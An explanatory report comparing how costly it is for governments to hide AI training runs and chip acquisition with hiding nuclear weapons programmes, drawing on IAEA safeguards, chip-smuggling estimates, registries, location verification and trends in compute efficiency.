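# How the costs of hiding AI training differ from those of hiding a nuclear programme

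## What hiding a programme costs, and what the nuclear record predicts

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Nearly all the others have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, never to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. A few governments broke this promise and worked towards a bomb in secret. Secrecy made their programmes more expensive, slower and less productive than they would otherwise have been. Much of what outsiders know about hiding a large technical project from other states comes from these cases.

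Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) policy now draw on those cases too. Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit the most capable AI systems, but the limits would achieve little if governments could break them undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they cover monitoring known computer chips at length but give less detail on finding hidden ones. Few governments will try to hide a large training run (the long calculation that produces an AI model) if doing so costs about as much as hiding a uranium plant. If it costs far less, the nuclear record is a poor guide to how well such treaties would work.

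### The concealment penalty

The concealment penalty is the disadvantage of hiding an activity compared with doing it openly. A covert project may spend more for the same output, produce less for the same money, or take longer. A government has some choice among these. For example, it can bury a large plant at great expense, or build a small one cheaply and wait longer for the result.

A state under a treaty has no lawful open version of its project to compare with, so the baseline for the cost of hiding is what an unhindered government or company would pay for the same kilogram of uranium or the same AI model.

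A simple sum puts the pieces together:

*Cost of a hidden project = open cost + purchase premium + siting and burying + suppressing signatures + working small or slowly + keeping people quiet + (probability of being caught × loss if caught)*

The concealment penalty is everything after the first plus sign.

- The purchase premium is what a buyer overpays because the seller, the middleman or the shipping papers have to hide who wants the goods and why.
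- Siting and burying covers tunnels and remote land, along with the roads and power lines that a convenient site would already have.
- A signature is any observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, chemicals or construction. Suppressing one takes equipment and usually some efficiency.
- Working small or slowly gives up economies of scale and pushes back the date of the result.
- Keeping people quiet was expensive even for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and had no inspectors to fool. At its closed town of Los Alamos, as AI Frontiers recounts in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the authorities separated working groups, housed scientists and their families in government-run homes and monitored all communication with the outside.
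- The loss if caught can be the whole project and more. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, as Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts in the magazine Asterisk.

These terms affect one another, so a government can't minimise them one at a time. Spending money on burial lowers the probability of discovery. Working slowly may lower it too, but it also gives the project's enemies more years to find it. In an invented example, a project with a 10% risk of discovery each year for seven years has a 1 − 0.9⁷ chance of being discovered, or about 52%. If working at half the pace halves the yearly risk to 5%, the project takes fourteen years and the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The overall risk has barely changed, but the wage bill has doubled. Working slowly makes a project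 appreciably safer only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the project.

Delay is also hard to express in money. A government at peace may put a modest price on losing a year, while one in a race might pay nearly anything to avoid it. Where there is no sensible price, it is better to report the delay in months alongside the total than to invent one. The delay should not be counted twice, as both lost time and the cost of working slowly.

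Robichaud writes that "a careful cheater is likely to succeed given enough patience," but the cheater he describes mostly stays inside the rules. The NPT lets states enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful uses, so a government can come very close to a weapon with little to conceal. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, call this strategy "hedging", a term they take from Vipin Narang, who distinguishes it from "hiding" a weapons effort and from "sprinting" openly for a bomb. A hedger avoids most of the concealment penalty until the last steps. Robichaud thinks Iran might already have succeeded if it had kept to that route.

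### How bomb material is made and measured

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain an explosion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining this material as the hardest step in making a weapon, with design and assembly relatively simple. Producing it is also harder to hide than assembly, because production gives off detectable emissions or requires large installations. Assembly can take place in small laboratories, as Allison and Herzog point out. Most of the nuclear concealment penalty therefore comes from producing fissile material.

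Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. Less than 1% is uranium-235, a slightly lighter atom that splits easily, and enrichment raises that share. *Uranium Enrichment* (2020), an explainer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two main methods, both of which start by turning uranium into a gas. In a gas centrifuge, the gas spins at high speed inside a cylinder. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, and the gas near the centre, which is slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next cylinder in a long line. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, sends the gas through walls full of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through a little more often. Diffusion uses far more electricity for the same amount of enrichment, and the last American diffusion plant closed in 2013.

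Reactor fuel needs 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, and weapons programmes usually enrich it much further. South Africa made uranium of 80 to 93% for its bombs with a third method, which spins the gas through a tapering tube; the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* says such processes use a lot of electricity and are generally uncompetitive. Inspectors worry most that the fuel and bomb routes share equipment. Baker notes that operators can rearrange fuel-making centrifuges to produce weapon-usable uranium.

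Plutonium forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs, and a chemical process called reprocessing then separates it from the rest of the spent fuel. A state can therefore build a bomb without enriching uranium to weapon grade, but it has to run a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The EU statistical office's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (Eurostat, 2021) defines the SWU as the standard measure of the effort required to separate isotopes of uranium. The number of SWU needed depends on how much uranium a plant processes and how far the plant enriches it. Plants can be compared in SWU whatever machines they use.

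The IAEA measures nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines as roughly the amount at which one can't rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20% enrichment. The figures allow for material lost in processing.

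Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the significant quantity as the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's, and Baker reports that some critics think a weapon could need between an eighth and half of the official amounts. Moore attributes the IAEA's unchanged figure to its budget, because halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often and the agency is chronically short of money.

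By the standard formula, producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 5,000 SWU. The French centrifuge plant Georges Besse II reached a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year at the end of 2016, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. At that capacity, it could do the separative work for one bomb in about six hours. A covert plant can therefore be a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial one and still enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

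### How inspectors look for it

The IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards, is mostly bookkeeping. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement under the NPT, declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras. How often they visit depends on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished bomb parts. The IAEA puts this at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months. The system covered 190 states in 2024, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International).

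Someone diverting nuclear material from a declared plant can take a significant quantity all at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or take small amounts over months, which it calls protracted diversion. Inspectors check stocks frequently to detect abrupt diversion, and carefully measure what enters and leaves the plant to detect protracted diversion. According to Baker, nobody is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards.

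But the agency's routine checks missed undeclared nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while under comprehensive agreements. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Good bookkeeping at declared plants seems to have made them a poor place to cheat, so governments that meant to cheat built secret sites instead and took on the cost of hiding them.

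After Iraq, states agreed a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which Robichaud reports is in force in 140 states. It lets inspectors ask for access to nearly any location and wipe surfaces for stray nuclear particles. Before inspectors go to a suspected site, something has to raise suspicion about it. Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable here, since the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants. Even with these powers, the agency is slow to conclude that a state is hiding nothing. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

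### How an AI model is made, and why someone might hide it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that uses them. Training sets the weights by repeating two steps an enormous number of times. The model makes a prediction from a batch of data, such as text, and then a training algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. Compute, the amount of calculation involved, is usually counted in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

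*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as the technical input to AI that governments can most easily control. The other two, data and algorithms, are information that people can copy. Compute comes from specialised chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them linked together, usually in a single data centre that draws a great deal of power. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced chips worldwide and matched 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.

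Unlike fissile material, a trained model is a file, and anyone who holds its weights can run it on suitable chips. This step, called inference, takes much less compute than training.

One reason to hide AI training would be to evade a treaty limit, though such treaties are still proposals. The typical proposal sets a compute threshold and requires outside monitoring of any group of chips large enough to cross it. A government that signed such a treaty and wanted a forbidden model would have to hide nearly everything, including the chips, the building, the power and the staff.

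Export controls give a narrower reason to hide. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to rival countries, and a buyer barred by those rules needs to hide the purchase, though it may be happy for the world to know about the model. Most of its concealment penalty will come from the purchase premium.

The third reason is to escape a rival's surveillance. A government might want this even if it has broken no rule, either to achieve surprise or to avoid sabotage and theft. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see clearly how far along their competitors are. It cites the surprise caused by cheap, capable models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and by the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957. Partial concealment may be enough for this purpose, because rivals can know that a data centre exists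 so long as they don't know what it is training. If they find out, the government may lose only its head start.

So hiding the same training run can carry a large penalty or a small one, depending on who must not find out. Nuclear history mostly concerns governments that faced the large penalty, because they had a treaty to evade and had to hide the whole programme.

### The compute-uranium analogy

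Scholars had already used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, but Baker's 2023 study was apparently the first to look closely at verification, which means checking whether parties keep an agreement. Baker expresses "qualified optimism" that preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level that states have managed before with nuclear weapons. The most important preparation, according to the study, is developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

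In "The Compute-Uranium Analogy", Appendix A of their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues compare making AI models with processing uranium. Miners dig ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into fuel or bomb material. Likewise, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips yields a model that may be more or less capable. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both need a physical input that is hard to make and possible to track.

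A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, since each does the processing, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel between the chains is loose in one respect, because the material processed in a data centre is data rather than uranium.

This comparison suggests a policy of accounting for chips as the IAEA accounts for uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the idea furthest, arguing that inspectors should track chips from production through resale because they could not count on spotting a secret data centre. Chips might be easier to track than nuclear goods in one way. Sastry and colleagues note that some steps in chip production depend on a single company, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

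They also list limits to the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can uranium, and many nuclear inspection methods depend on radiation. The release of model weights also has no nuclear parallel, because it would let a person with moderate skill skip the expensive training. Other writers, including Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs but still think the differences matter more.

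### Four predictions from nuclear history

Baker and Sastry et al. write mainly from the inspector's point of view. The same nuclear history suggests four things about what hiding a programme costs a government, and people often apply them to AI.

A state that wants to hide uranium enrichment has reason to build a small plant. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom and admitted to it in 2009. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, while the design for Iran's main plant at Natanz had some 50,000. A small plant suits a bomb programme because each weapon takes only a few thousand separative work units. The AI equivalent would be a covert project that trains on clusters small enough to pass for ordinary computing, which would work only if clusters of that size were enough for the training.

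Hiding slows progress. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Only North Korea got a bomb, and only after it left the treaty. This is decent evidence, but hiding was not the only obstacle. Some of the seven had weak industries, and others were stopped by air strikes, war or diplomacy. A state might also have built a bomb without anyone finding out, although a government that wants to deter its enemies has good reason to announce one.

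The Soviet case suggests that secrecy itself does not cause the delay. In 1949 an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and Robichaud notes that the Soviets tested one within months of the report. They hid their work from Washington and still went fast, because they could work at full scale on their own territory with no inspectors to avoid. Covert projects are probably slow because they have to stay small and buy supplies abroad.

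Hiding raises purchase prices. Exporting countries built up controls on nuclear goods from 1974 on, and Robichaud credits these controls and the laws behind them with making a bomb more expensive, slower and riskier to build. A Syrian purchase shows how the extra cost arises. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that can shield against radiation. It later told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. After Israel destroyed the suspected reactor, the Syrian agency stopped the deliveries and left the remainder with the supplier. This prediction has the weakest numbers behind it of the four, because the episode provides evidence of a cover story and an abandoned order but not of the price per tonne.

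Physical traces can prove that a state hid nuclear work once inspectors know where to look. At three suspect sites in Iran, IAEA inspectors took samples and found uranium particles altered by human activity, which Iran struggled to explain. A few particles were enough, because there are so few innocent ways for them to get there. Other states had tipped off the inspectors about at least some of those sites. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors overlooked the evidence for years.

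*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes much the same approach for data centres, using satellite and aerial images and suppliers' records to identify a suspect building, then an inspection to confirm or rule out the suspicion. According to the paper, these methods would probably work less well against sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and against training spread over many smaller clusters.

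## Getting the inputs in secret: bomb material and AI chips

Getting its inputs is one of the first things a covert project has to hide. A bomb needs fissile material or the machines to make it, and an AI model needs chips, usually thousands of them. People call both inputs scarce, which can mean that they are rare in nature, that few firms supply them, or that they have few lawful uses. Each kind of scarcity affects a secret buyer differently.

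The hard part of producing both bomb material and AI chips is the manufacturing, not finding the raw materials. Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and countries on several continents mine it. But highly enriched uranium does not occur in nature and plutonium barely does, so a state has to make them or get them from a state that has made them. Chips are mostly silicon, one of the most common elements on Earth.

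Four groups do nearly all the world's commercial uranium enrichment: Russia's Rosatom, China's CNNC, France's Orano and the British-Dutch-German Urenco. But a determined state can enrich uranium itself, as Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have done. Leading AI chips come from fewer suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the most advanced ones, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

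Bomb material and AI chips differ most in their lawful uses. A country without nuclear weapons has few innocent reasons to hold a lot of highly enriched uranium, mainly research reactors and medical isotopes. Millions of AI chips run ordinary business software, so a company can hold 10,000 of them without having to explain why, and an order for a forbidden project can look like any other.

| Input | Rare in nature? | Who supplies it | Lawful uses |
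|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | No | Many mining countries | Nearly all of it, mostly reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | Does not occur | A few states | Few |
| Centrifuge parts and materials | No | Several to dozens of firms per item | Many, for dual-use items |
| Leading AI chips | No | One dominant manufacturer | Nearly all of them |

The closest nuclear equivalent of an AI chip is a dual-use centrifuge part. Both are sold mostly to legitimate customers, and a secret buyer tries to look like one of them.

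### Does AI have an excludable input?

Some writers doubt that governments can control AI's inputs at all. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI lacks an "excludable" input, meaning one whose owners can keep others from getting it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.
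2. Nuclear technology has such a thing, in plutonium and enriched uranium.
3. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, and TSMC, ASML and the chip designer Nvidia do dominate its supply.
4. Even so, tight controls have not stopped advanced chips from spreading, as large-scale smuggling to China shows.
5. The dominance is temporary, because Chinese firms have strong reasons to catch up and expertise only slightly behind the best is already spreading.
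6. Compute is only one ingredient, and better algorithms can partly replace it.
7. So a control regime modelled on the nuclear one is unlikely to work for AI.

AI Frontiers overstates the contrast between copyable knowledge and nuclear technology's "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", because uranium ore isn't especially concentrated. Suppliers instead control enrichment and reprocessing, but not always successfully. Pakistan built its centrifuges from designs that one of its scientists had taken from the Netherlands.

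Critics' best reply to the argument is that chip manufacture is more concentrated than any stage of nuclear supply. The difference in supplier numbers that Sastry and colleagues point out supports this. Enrichment, with its four big groups, comes closest, but a state that all four refuse to supply can still build a small plant of its own. Building a substitute for TSMC and ASML is much harder. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 22 notable AI models made entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public. Only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

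This reply applies to chips still at the factory. Once they are on sale, the number of lawful buyers matters more than the number of makers, and the smuggling premise is stronger.

The premise about cartels also matters less for a treaty than for export controls, which have to keep chips out of a country. A treaty that included the chipmaking countries would only need inspectors to know where the chips were. Export controls can also help a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that they keep compute in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to agree to monitoring. The premise about algorithms is harder to answer, since it depends on how much compute a dangerous model will need in future.

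### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded the rules since then, and their trade is the best-measured case of people acquiring AI chips in secret.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of AI compute had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000 H100e, would be about a third of China's AI compute but about 3% of the world's.

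The method is to estimate the number of smuggled chips twice, once as they leave the lawful supply chain, which Epoch AI calls diversion, and once as someone passes them on to users in China. Every smuggled chip must go through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Epoch AI collected allegations of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s in computing power. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported.

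Epoch AI then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may have ended up elsewhere, and raised it to account for schemes that nobody noticed. The increase has the largest effect on the estimate. For it, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about 25% of diverted compute, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

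The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. The model allows for 38 to 150 that year, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and adds a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the simulated results from the resale and diversion estimates, giving more weight to diversion.

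The two medians are close, but this is only somewhat reassuring because they draw on some of the same cases and each involves a large guess. If the true detection rate is 10%, the diversion total is eight times as large as at 80%.

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulated two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk, and ship part of the order onwards. As a rough check, the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, whose stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed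 parts of the CNAS model.

Public records show much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, bundled into larger contracts with obscure suppliers, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million had reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Their combined value is about 0.6% of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents. An inspector with only paperwork would miss nearly all the smuggled chips.

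### What a smuggled chip costs

Epoch AI's list of cases includes three large orders with a reported resale price. Dividing by the number of chips gives the following prices, which include a share of the server around each chip:

| Order | Maker's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% |
| About 2,000 chips | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% |
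| 2,400 chips | Not given | $50,000 | Unknown |

The resale prices are within 8% of each other, so the two premiums differ so much mainly because the maker's prices do, and the $25,000 figure is approximate. The order of about 2,000 chips would have carried a premium of 37% over a maker's price of $37,500. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, a premium of 50 to 100%.

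Premiums rose sharply in 2026. In June, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that black-market prices in China had more than doubled. Six months earlier, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips had cost 4 million yuan, or about $570,000. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) found that even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

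By late November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). That is five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000. If US prices were similar a year earlier, the premium in China was close to zero at the end of 2025.

Only part of this premium is a concealment penalty. The price in Shenzhen also reflects how badly Chinese firms want chips that they can't legally import, and a buyer there may not be hiding from anyone. These prices wouldn't hold for a big order either. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 B300s would cost $42.5 billion at the top asking price, instead of $7 to 8.5 billion in the US. The black market probably couldn't supply that many, and trying to buy them would attract attention. The 2,400-chip order in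 the table was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

Higher prices also make smuggling more profitable. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls, had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

Some buyers can avoid the black market by renting chips, and then they have to hide only who is using the hardware and for what. Epoch AI's estimates leave out chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers used remotely, which US rules generally allowed at the time. The United States restricted this from 19 November 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers then offered thousands of B300s for resale, some of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms.

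### Why nuclear smuggling has no comparable price

The obvious nuclear comparison is the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had brought centrifuge designs to Pakistan from the Netherlands. From the 1980s the network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Estimates of the cost to Libya start at around $100 million, for an order that was to include about 10,000 centrifuges.

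That can't be turned into a percentage premium because no lawful seller offered Libya the same package, so there is no open price to compare. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without having run an enrichment plant, so it had paid for parts but had no bomb material.

Buying chips secretly mostly costs extra money, but buying centrifuge parts secretly also carries a serious risk of ending up with nothing that works. That risk is probably a bigger difference than any gap in price. A smuggled H100 does the same calculations as a lawful one and can be used as soon as it is in a suitable data centre. An enrichment plant needs full sets of precisely made centrifuge parts, and engineers who can get thousands of the machines to run together.

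### Hiding from an exporter and hiding from an inspector

Chip smugglers only have to deceive the exporting side, because buyers have little reason to hide the chips once they cross the border. Selling controlled chips is legal within China, and vendors advertise them online. The Tom's Hardware article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that banned chips reached a state company.

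A government breaking an AI treaty would have to hide its chips from inspectors for as long as it used them. The smuggling estimates measure how many chips a country could obtain when hardly anyone was looking for them after delivery, so they don't show how many it could hide under a treaty.

In other ways a government would have it easier than a smuggler. It could tell customs officers to ignore the shipments and falsify the records that inspectors asked for. If it had chip factories, it could take chips from the production line and pay no black-market premium.

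The easiest chips to hide would be those already in the country when the treaty began, because the government could leave them off its first declaration. Other states might not notice, because inspectors who don't know how many chips a country has can't tell whether its declaration is short. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100e, and that reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling.

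The black-market premium probably overstates what a country with its own chip industry or a large existing stock would pay. It may understate the cost for a country with neither, which would have to smuggle chips in and then hide them from inspectors.

### Registries and location checks

A registry of who owns each chip and where it should be could make chips harder to acquire in secret, as could location checks that test whether each chip is there.

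The Megaspeed case shows how a registry could reveal missing chips. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 became the second-largest case in Epoch AI's list. IAEA inspectors similarly compare a state's declared uranium with what they can find. Neither check shows where whatever is missing went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

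No general registry of AI chips exists yet. CNAS proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported or re-exported, or changes owner.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. The server sends a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer returns within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A server in Malaysia could therefore confirm that a chip is in or near Malaysia. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains, the weak point is the key, because someone who extracts it could answer from another device in the right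 place while the real chip is elsewhere.

Delays in real networks make the check less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell most countries apart, which is mainly what an export control needs. But a treaty inspector would want to know which building a chip is in, and a secret data centre could be within 20 miles of a declared one.

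In May 2025, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips. An early text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted periodic on-site audits or certifications by an American company instead of timed signals. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the Senate version would also let the Commerce Department keep records of each exported product and give chipmakers 180 days from enactment to add location verification.

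The chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, seems to have been more positive in private, though its representatives put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking.

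On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill was not yet law.

A few days earlier, on 30 November, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its location-checking software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about one in 200 of the advanced chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement.

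Because nearly all chips have lawful uses, most of the burden of chip controls falls on honest buyers. The US rules that restricted remote access in November 2026 also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. A sales executive at a server company with operations in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Nuclear controls seldom cause complaints on this scale, since few businesses need highly enriched uranium. The executive was more open to location checks, and would adopt Nvidia's software if it helped customers get approval for chips.

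Registries and location checks work better for chips not yet sold. A registry that starts in 2027 would miss hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled, though these will lose value as they age. American rules would also not cover chips that China makes for itself. For those, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, which only an agreement with China could give them.

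## How much is enough: a fixed amount or a moving target

The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb, measured in kilograms, has changed little since the 1940s, but the number of chips a government would have to hide to train an AI model keeps changing. That number falls over time if the government wants to match a model that already exists, and rises if it wants to keep up with its rivals' best models.

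### A slow plant still produces a bomb

A skilled designer may need less than the IAEA's significant quantities, which are 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. But a chain reaction dies out with too little material, so better engineering can lower the minimum only so far.

One bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, so a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year needs one year and a plant a fifth of the size needs five, but both end up with the same 25 kg. A bomb is worth having even if it comes late. North Korea first tested one in 2006, 61 years after the United States, and it still changed how other governments dealt with the country.

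Like enrichment, training adds up over time. A cluster of 10,000 chips can do in ten months roughly what 100,000 chips do in one. But AI methods improve during those ten months, whereas the separative work needed for a bomb stays the same however long the plant takes.

Falling compute requirements can even make it sensible to wait. Suppose the compute needed for a given model falls tenfold each year, and a hidden cluster would need three years to train it with today's methods. If the project waits ten months before it starts, training will take about five months, and the model will be ready after about 15 months instead of 36. If a centrifuge plant starts ten months later, it also finishes ten months later.

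### Matching an old model gets cheaper

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that this requirement falls about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The table applies those rates to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming the training time stays the same.

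| Yearly fall in compute | Chips needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 6× | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 |
| 10× | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50× | 2,000 | 40 | 1 |

After three years, the project still has to hide a large data centre if the rate is 2× a year, but only about 13 servers if it is 10×. Nobody can say how fast the concealment penalty for an old model shrinks without knowing which rate is right.

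The 6× row is the most recent of these estimates to come from a new statistical analysis, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper converts the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, to a single capability scale. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the models differ in size but share methods and data, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds on its own. Capability rises by 0.168 points each time compute grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Among the most capable models, capability rose by 0.297 points a year more than compute could explain. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

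The answer depends heavily on the first of those two numbers. Using only the Llama 2 family gives about 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20×.

Ho and colleagues looked at frontier models, but a project that wants to repeat an old result needs to know how much compute latecomers need to reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting advanced AI development, estimated this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it tracked the least compute that any model had used to get there. This minimum fell by a median of 16× a year, or about 60× by a weighted average. A commenter on the full version of the post objected that these results depend on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models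 would therefore look like a big improvement even if methods had improved only moderately. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20×, with a range from 2× to 200×.

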